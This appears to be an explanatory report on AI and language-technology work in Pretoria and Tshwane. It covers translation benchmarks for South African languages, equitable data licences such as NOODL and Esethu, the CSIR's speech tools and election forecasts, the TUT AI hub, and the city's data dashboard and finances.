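The small open model translated single sentences into the two South African languages as well as GPT-5.4 did. It had done so before the extra training too, so the new corpus only improved translation into the other languages. The commercial models had a clearer lead on whole documents, scoring 48.3 against 44.0 for the best open model. That lead may have grown, since GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's newest model.

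Abdulmumin and colleagues suspected that COMET, the program that produces these scores, had given high scores to some models for fluent text that strayed from the original. A speaker of the language would notice, but there are too few qualified speakers to check everything. In *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, Marivate (2026) argues that researchers can now build models much faster than communities can supply people to judge them, so some of the reported progress may not be real. Because Marivate chose representative papers instead of searching the literature systematically, the survey explains the problem better than it measures it.

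### Who should profit from the data?

Most of these datasets carry open licences, which let anyone use them on the same terms. Chijioke Okorie of the University of Pretoria and Melissa Omino of Strathmore University in Kenya think this is unfair. In *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (2025), they point out that a global technology company has the computers and staff to exploit a dataset at once, while a local start-up may still be applying for grants. They base their reasoning on a Constitutional Court case about copyright and blind readers, in which the court held that the law could not treat people as if their situations were similar when they were not.

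To illustrate the harm, Okorie and Omino tell a story about four African researchers who release language data without restrictions. A technology company then uses the data to build a translation tool that the people who supplied the data cannot afford. Okorie and Omino based the story on conversations with people in the field, so it shows how such harm can happen but not how often.

Their remedy is the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), which has different terms for different users. Okorie's Data Science Law Lab and DSFSI drafted it with Omino's centre in Nairobi and others, and launched it in Dakar in September 2024, according to CIPIT's *NOODL*. Lelapa AI, which Marivate co-founded, led work on another licence. In *The Esethu Framework*, Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) tried that licence out on a small isiXhosa speech dataset, for which eight people read articles from *Vuk'uzenzele*.

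| Licence | African companies | Companies in rich countries | What the speakers' community gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Commons Attribution (CC BY) | Any use, with credit | Any use, with credit | Credit for the dataset's creators |
| NOODL | May sell products only outside Africa and other developing countries | Must offer a benefit in return | Money, computing, collaboration or another agreed benefit |
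| Esethu | Commercial use without a fee | Must pay a fee | Paid work on new data in the same language |

NOODL's limit on sales is hard to reconcile with its purpose. A Pretoria start-up that used a NOODL dataset to build a Setswana speech tool could sell it in Europe but not in South Africa or Botswana, where nearly all Setswana speakers live. The rule protects communities from having to buy back their own data, but it also keeps the start-up out of its main market. Esethu avoids this problem by letting African companies sell anywhere.

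Esethu's weakness is its finances. Rajab and colleagues project that fees could expand a dataset from 10 hours of speech to 893 within a year. They assume monthly income that starts at 1% of the original dataset's cost and grows by 20% a quarter. On a plain reading, the year's income would total about 16% of that cost, enough for fewer than two more hours of speech. Reaching 893 hours would require many more paying customers than those assumptions suggest.

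The case for open licences is that they are simple, familiar and good for reuse. Swivuriso has a CC BY licence, although Marivate and Okorie were among its creators. They and their colleagues wrote that they had wanted openness, but that the choice also "underscores the shortcomings of standard licenses". Meta helped to pay for the dataset and is one of the companies best placed to profit from it. The team also published a statement against using the recordings to clone voices, but the licence allows any use with credit, and the statement may be hard to enforce.

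Creative Commons conceded in February 2026 that its licences cannot prevent extractive reuse. It added that funders often insist on them, which leaves researchers with little choice. Tarkowski's report for the Mozilla Foundation, *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing* (2026), supported the idea behind NOODL but described it as still an experiment, with one licence and one dataset. That count was slightly too low, since Maseno University in Kenya had adopted NOODL for data in the Dholuo language, and Mozilla Data Collective's *DataTrust Africa* (2026) lists a small set of Ugandan radio clips under it, all so far in English. Neither licence has yet been seriously tested, as it would be if a large company trained a model on the data and refused to pay.

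### AfriDSAI and the UN panel

The university has brought much of this work together in the African Institute for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence (AfriDSAI). Marivate is its founding director and Ruttkamp-Bloem is a senior fellow. The institute plans research on healthcare, agriculture and climate resilience, and wants to train African researchers and connect universities with business and government, according to the University of Pretoria's *AfriDSAI*. Google has given $1 million, partly for student and postdoctoral fellowships. The institute's results are hard to separate from those of older groups because researchers such as Marivate and Okorie write papers with both.

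Marivate also sits on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. ITWeb's *Prof Vukosi Marivate to serve on global AI panel* (2026) reported that the Secretary-General chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants. The General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 for three years. The panel will publish an annual assessment of existing AI research, according to UNRIC's *Anna Korhonen appointed for UN panel on Artificial Intelligence*. Members serve in a personal capacity, so Marivate represents neither the university nor the South African government.

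## What have the CSIR, Tshwane University of Technology and the city put into practice?

The CSIR has the most AI in use of the three. It sells speech software for South African languages, and the public can check its election forecasts. TUT hosts a hub of the Artificial Intelligence Institute of South Africa (AIISA), with projects in farming, public services and the motor industry, but the hub's results are harder to establish. The CSIR built a dashboard for the City of Tshwane, though the developers don't describe any use of AI in it.

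### Speech technology at the CSIR

The CSIR's voice computing group exists because global companies' voice products do not serve South African languages well enough, according to CSIR's *Voice computing*. The group adapts speech technology to these languages and builds the text and speech datasets this requires. It also hosts the Pretoria-based speech node of SADiLaR, the national centre for digital language resources.

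One of the group's products, Qfrency, turns written text into speech. CSIR's *Qfrency TTS* describes it as the first commercial engine to cover all eleven official spoken languages. Developers build it into screen readers, chatbots and automated phone lines. According to SADiLaR's *CSIR node*, Qfrency has male and female voices and one boy's voice, and the researchers are trying to make them sound more natural, especially in tone. Tone matters because in many African languages the pitch of a syllable can change the meaning of a word. Ordinary spelling rarely shows pitch, so the software has to infer it and can say the wrong word if it infers incorrectly.

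Qfrency is a commercial product, whereas most of the University of Pretoria's language datasets are free to reuse. Sales can help pay for maintenance, which researchers often struggle to fund after a grant ends. But a charity that wants a Tshivenda screen reader has to pay for a licence.

The CSIR also worked with a start-up on AwezaMed, a speech translation app for health workers and patients who do not share a language. By December 2020, five public hospitals and community health centres had spent three years testing a version for obstetrics, according to *Medical Speech Translation App for 11 South African Languages Adapts to COVID-19* (2020). At that stage it translated between English and Afrikaans, isiZulu or isiXhosa. A pilot like this can show that nurses are able to use the app during a consultation, but finding out whether it helps patients would require comparing consultations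 with and without it.

A newer project, Ngiyaqonda (isiZulu for "I understand"), helps people learn to read and speak. It combines software that generates sentences with software that recognises speech, and gives learners immediate feedback in isiZulu, Northern Sotho, English and Afrikaans, ITWeb reported. The need is great, since 81% of South African children in grade 4 cannot read for meaning. But a speech recogniser that makes mistakes will correct children who have read correctly. Whisper got about one Setswana word in eight wrong, even after training on Swivuriso. Recognition is easier in a reading tutor because the software is given the sentence the learner is meant to read. Even so, the CSIR would need to test it on children, whose voices differ from those of the adults who usually record speech data.

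### An election forecast that outsiders can check

On election nights, the CSIR predicts the final result while officials are still counting. The running total can mislead, because some areas finish sooner than others. Forecasters usually correct for this by grouping districts that voted alike in the past and using each group's first results to estimate the rest. This statistical method is much older than today's language models, but few of the CSIR's data projects are as easy to check. Leadership's *A national icon celebrates 80 years of touching lives through innovation* credits the CSIR with models that predict a result accurately from only 5% of voting stations.

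Two days after the municipal elections of 4 November 2026, Mawson (2026), in *CSIR algorithm puts DA Joburg vote off by six points*, compared the CSIR's projections with the official count. The projections were within 1.45 percentage points in Tshwane and neighbouring Ekurhuleni. For the Democratic Alliance (DA), they were 5.95 points too low in Johannesburg and 4.75 too low in Cape Town, and they were too high for the ANC in both cities. The model showed no projection for eThekwini, the municipality that contains Durban.

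The count was incomplete, so these gaps are not necessarily errors. Suppose a city's suburbs and townships cast equal numbers of votes, and a party wins 60% in the suburbs and 10% in the townships. Its final share will be 35%. But when officials have counted all the suburban votes and half the township votes, the party will have 43% of the count, eight points more than a perfect forecast.

The gaps in Johannesburg and Cape Town fit this pattern, since the DA is generally stronger in the suburbs and the ANC in the townships. But the gaps would look the same if the model had underestimated the DA, and only the final count can show which explanation is right. The comparison also doesn't test the claim about 5% of stations, because more than two-thirds of voting districts had declared by then.

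### The CSIR's budget, staff and computers

The CSIR's latest annual report covers the year to March 2026. The council had an income of R3.35 billion and met 28 of its 31 targets, according to ITWeb's *CSIR swings to R38.6m profit as income tops R3.3bn* (2026). It carried out 109% more projects to strengthen the state's capability than planned, and produced 88% more reports contributing to national policy. These figures cover the whole council, so they are weak evidence about its AI work, and the target for projects may have been too low.

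The council has also lost expertise. Van Rooyen (2026) reported in *CSIR cuts senior scientists as bonuses rise* that it retrenched ten principal researchers and lost 20 staff with doctorates, while its provision for bonuses rose by 15%. It is unclear how many of them worked on AI, but losing even one or two senior people could hurt a specialised group such as voice computing.

The CSIR's chief executive, Thulani Dlamini, named AI and big data as major areas for the future in Creamer Media's *The CSIR celebrates 80 years of supporting South Africa’s industry* (2025). He gave the example of using satellite data to advise farmers. Much of the CSIR's digital work is not AI, even when it is grouped with AI. At a recent conference on AI research, the CSIR presented a way to connect rural schools and clinics to the internet through unused television frequencies, ITWeb reported. The project belongs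 to Foundational Digital Capabilities Research, a science department programme that also includes voice computing.

Some of the CSIR's computing is also outside Pretoria. The national Centre for High Performance Computing, which the CSIR runs from Cape Town, gives researchers across the country access to a supercomputer.

### Should the CSIR help to regulate AI?

In its 2026 draft policy, since withdrawn, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies wanted the CSIR to do applied research, develop AI for various sectors and offer technical expertise. It also wanted the CSIR to "ensure the ethical use of AI technologies", which is a job for a regulator. The CSIR would have sat on the proposed National AI Regulatory Forum, alongside the Reserve Bank, the Information Regulator and the Competition Commission. The draft assigns each of these regulators a field, such as privacy or competition,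 but does not specify what the CSIR would oversee.

A good reason to include the CSIR is that regulators need engineers who can test a system and explain how it fails. But the CSIR also makes and licenses technology. It signed 18 licensing agreements last year and wants more research income from private companies, so it could end up advising on rules for its own products or its customers'. It would be safer if the CSIR tested systems and declared its interests, and the regulators made the decisions.

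### The AI institute's hub at TUT

The hub opened on TUT's Pretoria campus on 24 March 2023, four months after the institute's first hub opened at the University of Johannesburg's business school. Mondli Gungubele, the minister at the time, said each hub served particular parts of the economy. TUT's hub covered the motor industry, health, transport, digital identity and mobility, and Johannesburg's covered manufacturing, mining and criminal justice, according to the University of Johannesburg's *UJ and TUT collaborate to launch TUT Hub of the AI Institute* (2023).

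In practice, the two hubs' work overlapped. The South African Government's *Minister Mondli Gungubele launches TUT hub of Artificial Intelligence Institute* (2023) lists TUT's sectors as manufacturing, healthcare and farming, and the Johannesburg hub also covered manufacturing. Both hubs had a project called AI in Farming and Food Production. TUT's work included digital identity, while Johannesburg was working on biometric systems, which identify people by features such as faces and fingerprints. Some of this overlap may have been deliberate cooperation, but an outsider proposing a farming project could not have known which hub to approach.

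TUT's other projects were to train public servants in AI, modernise public services and improve the infrastructure of the motor industry. The minister described the two universities' projects as "already in place", so the institute is not solely responsible for them. Neither launch announcement gave a budget, staff numbers or a target for graduates. The head of the business school in Johannesburg said companies and public bodies had inundated his hub with requests to collaborate, which suggests interest but does not show results.

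TUT's vice-chancellor, Tinyiko Maluleke, offered a more useful standard than Gungubele's hope that South Africa would become a "significant player" in the Fourth Industrial Revolution, because it is much easier to check. He asked the audience to imagine Lerato, a prospective TUT student in 2025, who could apply for a room and funding in one place thanks to AI. That year has passed, so anyone can ask TUT's applicants whether they have such a service.

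Three years after the launch, in the 2026 draft, the DCDT called for a review of the institute's mandate and for enough money and staff to spread skills, entrepreneurship and applied research. This is fairly good evidence that the institute was short of resources and that its purpose was unsettled, because the department had helped found it and had little reason to exaggerate its problems. But departments often use policy documents to argue for bigger budgets, so it is not proof.

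The institute's mandate needed attention. The universities had wanted the institute to cover research, training, practical applications and ethics, but the draft also assigned applied research and ethics to the CSIR. On one page, the draft proposed "instituting a master institute" for applied research and start-ups, as if it would be new. Three pages later, under the heading "Master AI Institute", it proposed a review of the existing institute. The department also got the institute's name wrong, calling it the "Artificial Institute of South Africa".

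### Digital services in Tshwane

The mayor of Tshwane, Nasiphi Moya, gave her annual address on 16 April 2026, six days after the government published its draft AI policy. In *Address by Tshwane mayor, during the State of the Capital Address*, Moya (2026) set out six priorities, from financial stability to customer care. She reported on several digital systems but did not mention AI or present a smart-city programme (a plan to run the city with sensors and data).

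| System | Purpose | Progress by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry and bulk meters at reservoirs | Let staff monitor water from a distance | Installation complete |
| eHealth | Replace paper patient records and help to manage medicines | Pilot at one clinic, Karenpark |
| Tshwane App and WhatsApp channels | Let residents report faults and receive replies | In use |
| Digital security at Pyramid substation | Protect electrical equipment | Fitted |

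As Moya described them, these systems are ordinary digitisation, because they collect, store or pass on information. A system would use AI if, for example, its software learned from past meter readings to recognise the signs of a leak. Digitisation is still useful, because it helps a clinic find a patient's file quickly, and paper files have to be digitised before anyone can train a model on them.

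### How the dashboard works

The CSIR and the city announced their "integrated intelligence dashboard" on 1 June 2026. They had begun a proof of concept in 2025 to find out whether the CSIR could bring the city's scattered data together and present it usefully. The CSIR extracted the data from all of the city's weekly reports, and its software developers built a dashboard from scratch to display it. Officials can see the number of service requests, how long departments take to respond, the work planned for the week and the ten most pressing issues across the city. They can explore the data themselves, which should mean fewer meetings.

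The partners describe extracting data from weekly reports, although they call the system "real-time" and say it can capture live data from several departments. Suppose a pipe bursts in Mamelodi on a Monday, a crew repairs it on Wednesday and the department reports on Friday. The dashboard can't help anyone send a crew on Monday unless the department also supplies live data, but it can later help a manager notice that repairs take longer in Mamelodi than in Centurion.

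It also depends on what residents manage to report. The city's call centre receives 85,000 to 110,000 calls a month and has a response rate of about 88%, according to Moya. If that means the share of calls that staff answer, about 10,000 to 13,000 calls a month go unanswered. Unless those callers try again or use the app, the dashboard will not count their complaints. An area with poor phone access could then seem to have fewer problems than it does.

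The CSIR and the city gave no figures for the dashboard's cost, the accuracy of its data or its effect on services. It was too early to measure the effect on services, because the city had decided only in the previous few weeks to base its reporting on the dashboard. A fair test would compare repair times before and after each department began using it and check a sample of "completed" jobs on site, since a department can improve its recorded response times by closing requests too soon.

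The CSIR hosts the applications and databases on its own network to reduce the risk of cyberattack, and its lead developer, Tristan Davis, said the CSIR was encouraging the city to adopt stronger authentication. If the data include residents' names or addresses, POPIA requires the city to have a written contract that obliges the CSIR to keep them secure. The arrangement also leaves the city dependent on the CSIR, which would matter if the partnership ended.

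### Can the city build on this?

Money is one constraint. Moya told the council that when her coalition took office in October 2024, it inherited debts of more than R13 billion and a series of unfunded budgets. She argued that the city's finances are recovering, and said the National Treasury had confirmed that the 2025/26 budget was funded, the first in four years. The city's debt to the electricity company Eskom fell from R6.66 billion to about R4.73 billion.

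The recovery is incomplete by her own figures. The city's current ratio, its short-term assets divided by its short-term debts, rose from 0.61 to 0.72 in 2024/25, and she expected it to reach 0.86 in 2025/26. A ratio below 1 means the city has less cash and other short-term assets than it must pay within a year. It had enough cash to cover 25 days of costs, up from 17. These figures come from a politician in an election year, but even they show weak finances. That weakness helps to explain why a city might prefer sharing the CSIR's developers and servers to paying for a large system of its own.

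The quality of the city's records is a bigger obstacle to using AI. Moya said the Auditor-General, who audits public bodies, found after the 2023/24 financial year that these records were not always complete or reliable. The auditors qualified their opinion on that year's accounts in six areas, which means they could not accept those parts as accurate. In 2024/25 they did so in two areas, asset management and contingent liabilities (debts the city may have to pay, such as damages in a court case). A dashboard can make gaps in records easier to notice, but it can't fill them, and it may make poor data look more reliable than they are.

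The DA won the most votes in Tshwane in November, but the ANC and Moya's party, ActionSA, agreed to govern without it, as Pilane (2026) reported in *Mashaba’s manoeuvres win the day as ANC-ActionSA claim Gauteng*. Moya was re-elected mayor on 26 November, according to eNCA's *ActionSA's Nasiphi Moya re-elected Tshwane mayor* (2026). Her re-election makes it more likely that the city will keep the dashboard, though she could still change her priorities.

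The electricity network would be a good place to go further. Rolling blackouts surprised the city at the beginning of 2026 because, in Moya's words, "we underestimated the fragility of the network". More than half of its transformers are over 40 years old. Engineers elsewhere use machine learning to predict which equipment will fail. CSIR's *FDCR2025 Conference champions science-driven path to sustainable digital transformation* lists such predictive maintenance among the subjects at a 2025 research conference. A model for Tshwane would need the age, load and fault history of each transformer. A city that has trouble accounting for its equipment may well have gaps in both its engineers' maintenance logs and the asset register that auditors check. Better records would help engineers decide which transformers to replace first, even without the model.
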